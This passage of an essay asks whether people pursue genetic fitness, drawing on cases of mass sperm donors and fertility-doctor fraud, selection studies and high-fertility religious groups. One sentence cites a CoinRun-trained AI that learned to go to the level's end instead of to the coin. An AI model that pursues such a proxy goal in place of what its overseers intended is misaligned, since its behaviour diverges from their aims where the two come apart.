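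Some donors object when they learn how their sperm was used. *Sperm Donor Sues Because His Medical School Misused His Sperm* (Trachman, 2019) describes the case of Bryce Cleary, a doctor who sued his former medical school, saying it had pressured him into donating and then misused his sperm. A man who wanted to spread his genes would have welcomed extra children. So we can't tell which donors pursued fitness by counting their children. We have to know who decided on the number and what the donor did when he could have stopped.

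### Doctors who used their own sperm

Fertility doctors could once easily use their own sperm in secret. Before clinics could freeze sperm, they had to use it at once, and the doctor chose the donor. A fertility specialist in Stadtmauer (2026), *The Dutchman with 550 kids, Telegram's founder with 100*, says one man could donate to hundreds of women. When Donald Cline opened his clinic in Indianapolis in 1979, doctors still usually found donors themselves, mostly among medical students, and patients were told never to tell their children about the donation (The Hastings Center's *What's Wrong with a Fertility Doctor Using His Own Sperm?*). Because of this secrecy, a doctor who substituted his own sperm was unlikely to be caught until people could buy DNA tests.

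Cline told his patients that the sperm came from medical students, but for many of them he used his own. By the time prosecutors charged him with obstructing justice, one patient's daughter had found at least nine half-siblings, according to Above the Law's *I Want to Put a Baby in You* (2016). He later pleaded guilty, and DNA tests have since identified dozens more of his children. Jan Karbaat, a Dutch doctor who ran a sperm bank, fathered at least 49 children. Bertold Wiesner, whose clinic was in Britain, may have fathered 300 to 600.

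Other doctors did it much less often. Marvin Yussman of Louisville, Kentucky, admitted to using his own sperm about half a dozen times (BioEdge, *An even darker side to fertility fraud in the 60s and 70s*). As recently as August 2026, a woman and her son sued a retired Wisconsin gynaecologist after the son's DNA test revealed nine half-siblings, though no court had yet ruled on the claim (Gefen, 2026, *'I feel like I was raped'*). Not all of the men were doctors. Thomas Lippert, an employee of a sperm bank in Utah, turned out to be the father of a child born to a couple at the clinic in 1992 (BioEdge).

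Doctors who secretly used their own sperm are better evidence of a wish to spread one's genes than Simon or Meijer. A private donor may enjoy the mothers' gratitude or the contact with the children, and some have sex with the women. A doctor gained none of this by secretly using his own sperm. He would have earned the same fee with a student's sperm, and his patients would have been just as thankful. The only differences were that he didn't have to find a donor that day and the child was his. A missing donor could well fully explain Yussman's half-dozen cases. That explanation is much less plausible for Cline, who did it many times, though he may also have enjoyed the power over his patients.

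Even so, the doctors' behavior supports Pinker's claim that sperm banks were not "plagued" by this. A doctor who cared only about fitness would have used his own sperm for nearly every patient who needed a donor. Yussman evidently didn't, and the known offenders are few compared with all the doctors who had the opportunity. There must be more undiscovered offenders, since DNA tests expose a doctor only if his children take them and find each other.

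### What donors say they want

Kirk Maxey donated sperm twice a week from 1980 to 1994 and estimates that he has 400 children. In a *Newsweek* interview retold by Lahl (2010), a critic of the fertility industry, he said he needed money for medical school and wanted to help infertile women, because he loved having children himself and thought it wrong that these women should have none. Medical school doesn't take fourteen years, so paying for it can't have been his motive throughout. Maxey later regretted donating, and made his genome public so that his children could learn about their genetic inheritance.

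Simon also said that he wanted to help. Life.ru's *Обманывал родителей годами* (2026), relying on a Daily Mail report, reports that he wrote that the parents' gratitude and happiness had been his only motivation, and that the total was higher than he had thought, hoped or wanted. He has every reason to present himself this way. His behaviour suggests at least one other motive, since Hart van Nederland's *Nieuwe massadonor ontdekt* (2026) reports that he sent women sexual messages and had begun to offer his sperm through sex. Gratitude and sex are both proxies, and together they could account for much of what he did. They explain less well why he continued after more than a hundred children and lied to mothers to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably say that he had begun to compete for a record.

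The donors to the Nobel sperm bank, whom Pinker counted among his exceptions, are no easier to interpret. The journalist David Plotz, who wrote a history of the bank, talked to some of them and remained puzzled about why they had gone to so much trouble. He then tried to become a donor himself to understand them, although he had two children and wanted no more. Some of these men may have hoped to improve the human race. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* is based on the same hope and argues, very contentiously, that intelligent men should donate to raise the average intelligence of the next generation, though its author exempts himself.

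None of these men said they wanted more copies of their genes in the world. Some may have wanted this but been embarrassed to say so, and others may not have known their own motives. Men who appear in newspapers also aren't typical donors, most of whom give a limited number of samples to a clinic and never explain why.

The cases show that a few men will go to great trouble, and even break the law, to father children they won't raise. This would refute Pinker's statement if it were a claim about everyone, but he allows exceptions. We can't tell from these cases how common the wish is, because journalists report on the man with 199 children and not on men who wanted as many but stopped at the legal limit or were turned away by every clinic. To find out how many ordinary men share the wish, we need to know what prevents them from acting on it.

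### Which limits would stop a man who only wanted descendants?

The most basic limit is demand for donor sperm. Nobody knows exactly how many American births result from it each year, but *The Morality of Sperm Donation* quotes estimates of 30,000 to 60,000, perhaps more. At 25 children per donor, 60,000 births would require only 2,400 new donors a year. About 1.8 million boys are born annually in the United States, so only about one man in 750 could have 25 children this way, however much other men wanted to. If more men donated, each would have fewer children, because the number of births depends on how many women want a baby with donor sperm.

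Sperm banks' limited room for donors doesn't explain why so few men apply. Elite universities also have room for only a tiny share of young people, yet huge numbers apply. If men wanted to donate as much as students want to attend those universities, sperm banks would have long waiting lists and wouldn't need to pay donors.

Sperm banks turn away nearly everyone who applies. California Cryobank, one of the largest, accepted only 3–5% of applicants in 2001. It required donors to be at least 5 feet 9 inches tall and to have a college degree or be studying for one. The sociologist Rene Almeling later found that American banks rejected more than 90% of applicants, often because few men have a high enough sperm count. The banks she studied still had too few suitable applicants and paid finder's fees to get more.

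There are exceptions. Cryos once had so many donors that it began turning away men with red hair, because few customers asked for them.

The acceptance rate allows a rough estimate of how many men apply. If American banks need 2,400 new donors a year and accept 5% of applicants, they must receive 48,000 applications, or about one for every 38 men who reach adulthood. If donors average only ten children each, the banks need 6,000 donors and 120,000 applications, or one for every 15 men. On these figures, more than nine in ten American men never apply. Some of them know they are too short or lack a degree, and many live far from a sperm bank, but these obstacles are unlikely to account for all of them.

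The law limits donors too. EenVandaag's *Massadonoren blijven opduiken* (2026) reports that since 2025 a Dutch donor can help at most 12 women or families, and clinics can check a national register. British donors may give to ten women. In British records, 500 anonymous donors had each fathered ten or more children, for a total of 6,111, or about 12 per man. Such limits prevent a donor from having hundreds of children through clinics. A man who wants descendants can still gain from donating, since 12 children is several times what most men have. The limits also don't apply outside clinics, where Simon found many of the women.

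Many men are put off donating by things that would hardly matter to someone who cared only about passing on his genes. Donors have to abstain from sex for two or three days before each visit, often every week for a year. They may also hear from the children one day. The Netherlands banned anonymous donation in 2004, as EenVandaag's *Massadonoren* (2026) notes, and other countries have done the same. An American donor quoted in *The Morality of Sperm Donation* said that his bank paid $20 per sample to men who stayed anonymous and $125 to men who agreed to be identified, so its donors evidently care a lot about their privacy. He added that several women had refused to date him because he was a donor. The loss of anonymity helps explain why men don't donate, but only because they value other things more than having descendants.

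The payments show that banks don't find enough suitable men who are eager to donate, but not that no man would pay to do it. A bank would save little by looking for unpaid donors, since it pays a donor $35 to $50 for a sample that it sells for about $400 to $1,000. A bank that charged donors would probably also lose customers, since few women would want a donor who had paid to father as many children as possible.

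Private donation is a better test, because a man needs no clinic's approval and, in the Netherlands, faces no limit on how many children he fathers. If thousands of Dutch men had been competing to father children online, women would have had many donors to choose from, and one man should have struggled to reach 199 children. Simon's success suggests, but doesn't prove, that he had few rivals, since women may strongly prefer a donor who has already fathered healthy children, and he may have been unusually persuasive. Other men may also have stayed away because they feared that a court would make them pay child support.

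### Men who can afford surrogates

Very rich men face almost none of these limits. They can buy eggs from donors and pay surrogates, women who carry a child for somebody else, so they don't need a clinic to accept them as donors or a woman to choose them. Mitsutoki Shigeta, the son of a Japanese billionaire, had more than a dozen children through surrogates in Thailand, and in 2018 a court in Bangkok gave him sole custody of 13. The founder of a surrogacy company said he had told her that he wanted 10 to 15 babies a year for as long as he lived, and that a big family would help him win elections.

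Xu Bo, who made his fortune from video games in China, has more than 100 children born to surrogates in the United States, according to his company. In 2023 he told a court in Los Angeles that he hoped for about twenty American-born children, preferably sons, who could one day run his business. The judge refused to make him the legal father of four more children. Wanting heirs for a company is different from wanting to pass on one's genes, but Xu spent a great deal of money on having genetic children when he could have adopted or hired his successors.

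Few others have done what these men did, even among those who could easily afford it. A surrogate birth in the United States commonly costs between $100,000 and $200,000, so a man with a billion dollars could pay for a hundred of them with 1–2% of his fortune, and hire people to raise the children. The world has about three thousand billionaires, most of them men. Some may have large families that they keep secret, and older ones made their money before surrogacy was widely available. Still, nearly all of them seem not to have done so, and demand, screening and legal caps can't explain why. The most likely reason is that they want children they know and have time for, and a hundred would be too many for that.

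## Is natural selection still acting on how many children people have?

Natural selection doesn't require anybody to want descendants. Suppose everyone in a population wants exactly two children, but half of them carry a genetic variant that makes people careless with contraception. The careful half have 2.0 children on average and the careless half have 2.2. If children inherited the variant intact, the careless share of the population would grow from 50% to 52.4% in one generation. Selection would favour carelessness even though nobody was trying to spread their genes and the careless half had more children than they wanted.

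Evidence that selection continues therefore can't show that people pursue genetic fitness, but it can show how quickly and in which direction human desires and habits might still be changing.

### How biologists measure selection

Biologists usually start by calculating each person's relative fitness, which is their number of children divided by the average for people born in the same year. The variance of relative fitness sets an upper limit on selection, since no trait could gain an advantage if everybody had the same number of children.

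Small families don't necessarily lower this limit. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf, Stulp and colleagues, 2015) reports that women aged 45 or over in a British twin registry had 2.07 children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.21. Relative fitness then has a standard deviation of 1.21 ÷ 2.07 = 0.58 and a variance of 0.34. *Evidence for evolution in response to natural selection* (Milot, Mayer and colleagues, 2011) reports that mothers who married between 1800 and 1939 on Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec, had 7.0 children on average, with a standard deviation of 4.1. Their relative fitness also has a variance of 0.34. The island variance would be higher if it included childless women, but the British families, less than a third as large, clearly still leave plenty of room for selection.

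Biologists test whether selection favours a trait by calculating the selection differential, *S*, which is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. It equals the trait's average when each person is counted once per child, minus its average when each person is counted once. The half IQ point that Bratsberg and Rogeberg found among Norwegian men was a selection differential.

The selection gradient, β, is the change in relative fitness that goes with a one-unit change in a trait, with other measured traits held fixed. Many researchers study one trait at a time, and then β is *S* divided by the trait's variance. They often measure the trait in standard deviations so that they can compare selection on different traits, such as height and age at first birth. A standardised gradient of −0.30 means that people one standard deviation above the trait's mean have 30% fewer children than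 the population average.

Selection changes the next generation only if the trait is heritable. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that goes with genetic differences. The breeder's equation combines it with the selection differential to predict the change in the trait's average over one generation:

*R* = *h*²*S*

This equation can give wrong predictions. Suppose that well-fed girls grow up to have their first child earlier and also to have more children. Age at first birth will then be correlated with family size, and it may be partly heritable, but the genes that affect it need not be the ones that lead to more children. Bolund, Bouwhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing*, therefore recommend the Robertson–Price identity, in which the expected change equals the covariance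 between relative fitness and the heritable part of the trait. Differences in upbringing no longer bias the prediction, but the method requires large family trees or genetic data.

### How heritable is the number of children?

Studies of twins have shown that the heritability of the number of children people have is clearly above zero. Many researchers once expected it to be near zero, because selection tends to use up genetic variation in fitness. Mills and Tropf (2015), in *The Biodemography of Fertility*, name this expectation as one reason demographers neglected genetics.

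Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. Among Danish twins born between 1953 and 1959, the correlation in number of children was about 0.30 for identical pairs and 0.13 for fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference gives a rough heritability of 0.34, close to the 0.30 researchers got from a fuller model.

Geneticists can also compare unrelated people. Some pairs share slightly more DNA than others, and if these pairs also have more similar family sizes, genes are probably part of the reason. Tropf and colleagues used this method on 6,758 British and Dutch women. *Evidence of directional and stabilizing selection in contemporary humans* (Sanjak, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2018) used a related method on more than 270,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

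| Population | Method | Number of children | Women's age at first birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish women born 1880–1890 | Twins | 0.43 | – |
| Swedes born 1915–1929 | Twins | 0.24 | – |
| Danish women born 1931–1952 | Twins | – | 0.002 |
| Danes born 1953–1959 | Twins | about 0.30 | – |
| Finnish women born 1950–1957 | Twins | – | 0.26 |
| British and Dutch women | DNA of unrelated people | 0.10 | 0.15 |
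| UK Biobank women | DNA of unrelated people | 0.056 | – |
| UK Biobank men | DNA of unrelated people | 0.033 | – |

The DNA estimates are lower partly because they cover only common genetic variants. Twin studies may also overestimate heritability, if identical twins have more similar lives than fraternal twins for reasons other than their genes. The true values for recent generations probably lie between the two.

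Even a low heritability makes selection possible. If we count the British women once for each of their children, their average family size rises from 2.07 to 2.78, so *S* is 0.71 children. With a heritability of 0.10, the breeder's equation predicts that the next generation would have 0.07 more children per woman if nothing else changed. But a great deal else changes, and birth rates in most rich countries have fallen by much more than that.

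The heritability of fertility also changes over time. In Denmark it was about 0.40 after each of the two great declines in fertility, at the end of the nineteenth century and in the second half of the twentieth, but close to zero in between. Mills and Tropf explain this with the demographer Richard Udry's idea that inherited inclinations make little difference when strict norms govern when people marry and how many children they have, but matter more when people are free to choose. A study of 100,000 pairs of siblings in the Dutch province of Zeeland supports this idea, since heritability rose during the first decline, with the largest rise among women in cities and in places with a liberal religious climate.

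### How much should selection change the age at first birth?

Researchers have found the most consistent selection on age at first birth, because women who start earlier tend to have more children. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, measured this selection using the country's population register, for people born between 1925 and 1977. The selection gradient was −0.30 among mothers with only a primary education, −0.20 among those with secondary or vocational education, and −0.14 among those with a university-level education. Fathers' gradients were close to −0.20 at every education level.

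These gradients are standardised, since Meitern and Hõrak measured each parent's age in standard deviations from the average for the same birth year. To predict a change in years, we have to multiply the gradient by the standard deviation and the heritability. Tropf and colleagues give a heritability of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 4.74 years for their British sample:

*R* = 0.15 × (−0.30) × 4.74 ≈ −0.21 years

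Using the Dutch sample's standard deviation of 4.26 years gives a result of −0.19. Selection this strong would bring the average first birth forward by ten or eleven weeks per generation, or by about five weeks for university-educated mothers. Misreading −0.30 as a gradient per year of age would lead to a predicted change of a whole year.

The calculation combines Estonian selection with British and Dutch heritability, so it gives only the order of magnitude. We can check it with the Robertson–Price identity by multiplying the genetic correlation between age at first birth and number of children, which Tropf and colleagues estimate at −0.62, by the standard deviations of the heritable parts of the two traits. These are √0.15 × 4.74 years for age at first birth and √0.10 × 0.58 for relative fitness. The result is again −0.21 years for the British women, and −0.17 for the Dutch. The genetic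 correlation has a standard error of 0.27, which is too large for us to expect such close agreement. Sanjak and colleagues found nearly the same correlation, −0.59, in a much larger sample.

Tropf and colleagues report that women's average age at first birth has risen by four to five years since the 1970s in nearly all European countries and the United States. Among university-educated Estonian women, it rose from 24.4 for those born in 1966 to 27.4 for those born in 1977. If selection lowers the age at first birth by 0.2 years per generation, it would need 20 to 25 generations, more than five centuries, to undo the four-to-five-year rise. Tropf and colleagues call this an "evolutionary override" by the environment. Women in recent generations may be genetically disposed to start having children slightly earlier than their grandmothers were, but contraception, longer education and paid work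 have led them to start much later.

The Estonian gradients probably understate selection. Meitern and Hõrak could include only parents, because people without children have no age at first birth. They cite evidence that genetic variants for a later first birth also make childlessness more likely. But even if the true gradients were twice as strong, the predicted change would be less than half a year per generation.

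### Has any population responded?

Île aux Coudres provides the best evidence that selection has changed the timing of births in a recent population. Thirty families settled the island in the eighteenth century, and their descendants mostly married one another. The families had similar amounts of land, the same religion and no birth control. Milot and colleagues used church registers to follow women who married between 1800 and 1939. The average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22 over that period.

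A four-year fall in age at first birth could easily come from better food, so Milot and colleagues used the family tree to estimate each woman's breeding value, the part of her age at first birth that she owed to her genes and could pass on. If a woman's sisters, cousins and aunts all had children young despite growing up in different households, her breeding value is probably low. Breeding values fell by about three years between the earliest and latest women. The team then simulated random genetic drift and found that the probability of a change that large was under 1%.

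That result comes from 572 women. Some had unusually long gaps between births, perhaps because they had trouble conceiving or had left the island for a time. When Milot and colleagues excluded these women, 363 remained, the estimated genetic change shrank to 1.7 years, and the probability of so large a change by chance rose to about 6%. It is also difficult to separate genes from family habits on a small island, though growing up in the same household seemed to make almost no difference. If nutrition had improved, children's survival should have improved too, but it didn't. A later study of the island, *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a contemporary human population*, attributes 15.9% of the variation in women's contributions to population growth to their age at first birth, and 6.1% to genetic differences in that age.

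The breeder's equation predicts a larger fall in age at first birth than actually occurred on the island. With a selection gradient of −0.486, an estimated heritability of 0.55 among the 572 women, and a standard deviation of 4.3 years, the average should have fallen by about 1.1 years per generation, or more than five years over the whole period. The actual fall may have been smaller partly because women who started early also tended to stop early, which reduced their advantage.

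Selection had no such visible effect in Finland. Bolund and colleagues studied 1,229 women and 1,093 men from seven farming and fishing parishes, with family trees up to twelve generations deep. As on Île aux Coudres, age at first birth was heritable and had a strong genetic correlation with fitness. Yet Meitern and Hõrak note that age at first birth stayed fairly high for 350 years. Poverty may be part of the explanation. *Natural Selection on Female Life-History Traits in Relation to Socio-Economic Class*, another study of pre-industrial Finland, reports that selection for having a first child early was strongest among the poorest mothers. But richer women had their first child earlier, perhaps because poor couples had to wait until they could afford a family.

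The best-known American research uses the Framingham Heart Study, which has recorded the health of people in a Massachusetts town since 1948. Stephen Stearns and his colleagues analysed 2,238 postmenopausal women from two generations (*We're not there yet*, Yale Alumni Magazine). Women who were shorter or heavier, or had lower blood pressure or cholesterol, had more children. The team projected that if this continued for ten generations, the average woman would be 2 centimetres shorter and 1 kilogram heavier, and would have her first child about five months earlier (Discover). That is half a month per generation, about a fifth of the change implied by the Estonian gradient. Stearns's team adjusted for social and cultural differences between the women, which may explain some of the difference. Tropf and colleagues caution that researchers who compare relatives, as in the Framingham research,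 can mistake the effects of family norms for those of genes.

Ancient DNA covers a much longer period. Nautilus reports that Reich and colleagues found signs of selection on hundreds of genes in DNA from about 16,000 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 10,000 years. Most of that selection took place when many children died young, so we can't infer from it which traits raise fertility where nearly all children survive.

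### Body size, education and polygenic scores

UK Biobank is large enough for researchers to detect very weak selection. Sanjak and colleagues related family size to dozens of traits in 217,728 women and 158,638 men. They found significant selection gradients for 23 traits in women and 21 in men, but most were tiny. Taller women had slightly fewer children (a gradient of −0.028) and taller men slightly more (0.022). These gradients are about a tenth as large as those typical of other species. Sanjak and colleagues don't expect selection to explain recent changes in any of the traits.

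The gradient for education was −0.061 in women and −0.009 in men. In a population that averages two children, a woman one standard deviation above the mean in education would have about 0.12 fewer. But when Sanjak and colleagues took women's age at first birth into account, the sign reversed, and more educated women had more children than less educated women who had started at the same age. Women with more education seem to have smaller families because they start later.

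In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) studied genetic predictions of traits instead of the traits themselves. They calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 people in UK Biobank and compared them with the number of children for the 348,595 who were old enough to have completed their families. People whose scores predicted more education, higher earnings or better health tended to have slightly fewer children. Volunteers for health studies are healthier and better off than other people, so Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui weighted the data to correct for this. They then found significant selection on 23 of the 33 scores.

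The associations were strongest among people with low incomes or little education, and among those who lived without a partner. They were reversed among mothers who had their first child at 22 or later. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this with a standard economic idea. A higher wage makes children easier to afford, but it also means losing more earnings when taking time away from work. For people on low wages, and especially for single parents, the lost earnings matter more, so those who could earn more have fewer children. At higher incomes the two effects roughly cancel out. On this account, selection is acting on whatever helps people earn money in twentieth-century Britain, which could be quite different from what it acted on in other times and places.

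Findings about education are easy to exaggerate. Selection on the scores was weak, and the average scores that changed consistently moved by only about 5% of a standard deviation across 30 years of births. Emigration or differences in who volunteered could have produced some of that change. The participants were white British people born before 1970, and fertility patterns may have changed since. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui also stress that their estimates are correlations, since a score for education partly reflects the homes people grew up in. None of this research compares populations, and it can't explain differences between them.

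Results from other countries are mixed. Meitern and Hõrak cite a study of 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, in which people whose education scores were higher had fewer children and the average score fell slightly over time. This was also true among the men, even though men with more education did not have fewer children. In Estonia, women with a primary education averaged 2.14 children and university-educated women 1.74, but men with a primary education averaged 1.64 and university-educated men 1.98. The register doesn't name every father, and if the missing ones are mostly men with little schooling, the true difference among men is smaller. Women in rich countries have spent more and more years in education despite selection in the opposite direction.

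### When could selection strengthen the wish for children?

We can't infer what people want from selection on age at first birth or education scores. A woman may have her first child at 20 because she longs for a baby, because her contraception failed, or because everyone she knows has children at that age. If any of these paths to early motherhood is partly heritable, selection favours it. Selection would make people want children more only if those who want them more also have more of them, and for partly genetic reasons. Kirk, Blomberg and colleagues (2001), who studied selection in a large group of twins, add that the same variants must not have other effects that counteract the change.

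With reliable contraception, how many children people have depends more on how many they want, and there is evidence that this desire is partly heritable. Researchers asked Danish twins when they had first tried to conceive, which depends on choice as well as biology. The heritability of this timing was 0.52 for women and 0.35 for men, higher than for the number of children they had. In an American survey that Mills and Tropf describe, genetic differences affected how many children people wanted, which in turn affected when they had their next child and how many they eventually had.

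Even so, the wish for children probably accounts for only a small part of current selection. Only about 10% of the genetic variance in how many children the Danish twins had overlapped with the genetic variance in when they first tried to conceive. The rest presumably reflects other factors, such as how easily people conceive or find a partner. If the Danish estimates are right and we use the British variance in family size, selection would make women first try to conceive only about 0.07 standard deviations earlier per generation. It would have to continue for many generations to make an obvious difference, and the Danish record suggests that genetic influence on fertility can nearly vanish within a few decades when norms change.

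Selection on the desire for children might be strongest among high earners. In Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui's economic model, parents weigh income against children, and a stronger preference for children adds more to family size when people can earn more. They concluded that inherited differences in this preference couldn't explain their results, because selection on the 33 scores was weakest among the well-off. But those scores predict traits such as education and body weight, and a score for the desire for children could show a different pattern.

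A stronger wish for children would still be a proxy for genetic fitness. Selection could replace it with a wish for genetic descendants only if the two wishes often led people to have different numbers of genetic descendants, and at present they rarely do. Few people adopt, and many of those who do couldn't have had another genetic child anyway, so a genetic variant that made people refuse to adopt would spread hardly any faster than one that didn't. Training an AI on CoinRun had the same limitation, because the coin was always at the end of the level, so going to the end earned the same reward as going to the coin.

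Sperm donation is different, because even a donor who keeps to the legal limits can have several times as many children as other men. If eagerness to donate were heritable, it could spread quickly even if it started out rare, at least until donors outnumbered the women who wanted their sperm. But selection would favour donors equally whether they wanted to spread their genes or enjoyed the mothers' gratitude.

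## Will groups with very large families come to dominate, and is that a pursuit of fitness?

A few religious communities in rich countries have three or four times as many children as the people around them. Ordinary couples in these communities leave more descendants than almost any couple elsewhere, without using sperm banks or surrogates. If their birth rates stay this high, their descendants could one day outnumber everyone else's, and today's low birth rates would prove temporary.

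Whether these groups come to dominate depends on both their birth rates and their retention, the share of children raised in a group who stay in it as adults. A community whose women have six children each will still shrink if more than two-thirds of the children leave.

### Births and departures in four communities

The Amish are a Protestant community who travel by horse and buggy and restrict many modern technologies. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that 421,200 of them lived in North America in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. At that rate, their population doubles about every 22 years. Nearly all the growth comes from births. The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that he and his colleagues had found only 154 converts over the past 70 or 80 years.

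Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, estimated Amish birth rates from a large government survey and from 71 directories in which Amish communities list their own households. In the survey, they identified people who spoke Pennsylvania Dutch, the German dialect of most Amish. Both sources gave a total fertility rate of just over six children per woman since 2000. The rate among all Pennsylvania Dutch speakers rose in the 2000s and then fell somewhat, but it rose among speakers of Germanic languages who had no telephone and so probably belonged to stricter churches. Any decline in Amish fertility is slow.

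Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox, Jews are a much larger group. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, put their number in Israel at 1.31 million, or 12.9% of the population. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, put it at 1.45 million, or 14.3%. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because Regev and Miletzky had to infer who is Haredi from data such as schooling and place of residence. Both reports show that fertility has fallen by about one child per woman since the early 2000s, to between 6.2 and 6.5.

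Haredi fertility may fall further. Taub Center's *Israel 2025* (2025) projects from the behaviour of women now in their twenties that Haredi women will average 4.3 children by the end of the 2030s. That could be too low, because young Haredim are marrying later and may just be delaying some births. The share of 18-to-24-year-olds who are married fell from 46% in 2014 to about 35% in 2024.

Demographers once used the Hutterites, who live in farming colonies and share their property, as their standard example of people who didn't limit births. According to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*, married Hutterite women born up to the early 1900s had around ten children each. Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports that the figure had fallen to 4.8 by 1990, and that there were 58,392 Hutterites in 544 colonies in 2024. Their population had grown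 by between 5% and 24% in the preceding fifteen years, far more slowly than the Amish population. Steven Nolt, whose research centre carried out the census, suspects that standardized colony housing is part of the reason, since a Hutterite couple can't just add a room.

Laestadians, members of a conservative Lutheran revival movement, are harder to count. N-IUSSP, a magazine of population research, points out that they belong to the state church, so the registers don't distinguish them from other Lutherans. Terämä estimates that Finland has about 100,000. In 2000, Finland's total fertility rate was 1.7, but it was as high as 3.1 in some places in the northern province of Oulu, where the movement is strong. The Laestadians' own rate was probably higher, because those places also had residents who weren't Laestadians.

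| Group | Population | Children per woman | Retention | Trend in fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish, North America | 421,200 (2026) | just over 6 | 85% or more | little change since 2000 |
| Haredim, Israel | 1.31–1.45 million (2025) | 6.2–6.5 | 86.5% | down from over 7 |
| Hutterites, North America | 58,392 (2024) | 4.8 (1990) | 98% into the 1970s, lower now | down from over 10 |
| Laestadians, Finland | about 100,000 | – | – | – |

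### Large families can become small quickly

A list of today's high-fertility groups leaves out those whose families have already shrunk. In the 1970s Arab citizens of Israel had more children than Haredim did, with a peak of 6.2 per woman. Anyone who had assumed that this would continue would have been badly wrong, because the rate is now 2.6. In Britain, practising Catholic women born in the 1930s averaged 3.5 children, while those born in the 1950s had only about enough to replace themselves, according to *Religion and Fertility in Western Europe*. (The average for the youngest women in the study was back up to 2.5.)

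Forecasters have lowered their expectations for the Haredi share of Israel's population, and none of the newer forecasts comes near a majority. An official projection once put the share at 32% by 2065. Regev and Miletzky now expect about 23%, or 5.1 million people, if fertility stays at 6.2 children per woman, and 18% if it averages 5. The Taub Center projects fertility of 4.3, which is below even Regev and Miletzky's lowest scenario. The Israel Democracy Institute expects faster growth, to about 22% by 2050.

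Still, to gain on its neighbours, a minority only needs a birth rate that stays higher than theirs, even if it isn't the highest in history. How long it stays higher depends on how much children resemble their parents.

### Does family size run in families?

*Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* (Murphy, 2013) compared the number of siblings people had with the number of children they had, using surveys from 28 countries. The median correlation was 0.14. Each additional sibling was associated with about 4% more children, or 3% after adjusting for education. In the largest set of surveys, people who grew up without siblings had 1.50 children on average, while those with five or more had 2.23.

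This link is real but weak. A correlation of 0.14 means that the size of the family people grew up in accounts for about 2% of the variation in the size of the family they have. The link also seems fairly new. Murphy cites a correlation of only 0.02 among English mothers and daughters between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, when couples had less control over births and so less opportunity to follow their parents' example.

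Murphy found no sign that the link was weakening, but Beaujouan and Solaz (2019), in *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, found that it had weakened a good deal in France. They used a survey attached to the 2011 census, with 136,735 women born between 1922 and 1966. After adjusting for the women's education and occupation and for their parents' background, they found that the link was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the 1920s. For men it weakened by about a third. By then more than 40% of people were having exactly two children, and those from large families differed mainly in being more likely to have a third.

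The two studies' results differ less than they seem to. Without adjustment, the French correlation for women was 0.15 among both the oldest and the youngest, with a peak of 0.19 in between. The unadjusted figure is the better guide to future population, because large families still produce more large families even if the reason is that their daughters leave school earlier and therefore have more children.

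In the British twin data from the previous section, the average child came from a family with 0.71 more children than the average woman had. With a correlation of 0.14 between parents' and children's family sizes, the next generation would keep about a seventh of that difference, which would raise the birth rate by about 0.1 children per woman.

Any further increase depends on what parents pass on. If people are influenced only by the size of the family they grew up in, a seventh of the first increase carries over to the next generation, and the total gain never exceeds about 0.12. A country where the correlation has existed for several generations would already have had nearly all of that gain. If parents instead pass on a lasting disposition, as they do with genes, the gains accumulate, and birth rates could rise by half a child in five generations. The actual effect is probably somewhere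 in between, since Murphy cites evidence that grandparents' family size has an independent effect.

### What the models predict

Demographers who model this disagree for much the same reason. Collins and Page (2019) treat fertility as a heritable trait in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*. In their model, children of large families make up more of each generation and partly share their parents' tendency to have many children, so birth rates recover and the world's population grows larger than the United Nations expects.

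*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models lifestyles that people can learn from their parents or from others. Here too, inheritance from parents pushes birth rates up, but low fertility can last if new lifestyles that go with small families keep appearing. According to Colleran's summary of such models, they have to appear faster than selection acts against low fertility. That has arguably been true for the past two centuries, and nobody knows whether it will stay true.

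Arenberg and colleagues (2022) object to the more confident forecasts. They argue in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that a population can shrink forever even though children take after their parents. An example with two groups shows why.

Suppose that women in a minority have six children each and 85% of the children stay. Women in the majority have 1.6, and people who leave the minority adopt the majority's family size. Count only women, and assume that half of all children are girls, that they all survive, and that nobody converts to the minority. A minority woman then has three daughters, of whom 2.55 stay and 0.45 leave. A majority woman has 0.8. If *r* is the number of minority women for each majority woman, then in the next generation

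*r* becomes 2.55*r* ÷ (0.8 + 0.45*r*).

We start the minority at *r* = 0.001, close to the Amish share of the US and Canadian population. The table compares it with a minority that has four children per woman and keeps 70% of them as members.

| Generation | Minority's share with 6 children and 85% retention | Minority's share with 4 children and 70% retention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.5% |
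| 5 | 23% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 64% | 5% |
| 10 | 79% | 18% |
| 15 | 80% | 45% |
| Eventually | 80% | 50% |

The first minority exceeds half the population in the seventh generation, perhaps two centuries from now. The second approaches half but never exceeds it, because people keep leaving it for the majority. In the first case, the total population falls by more than half before the minority is large enough to make up the loss.

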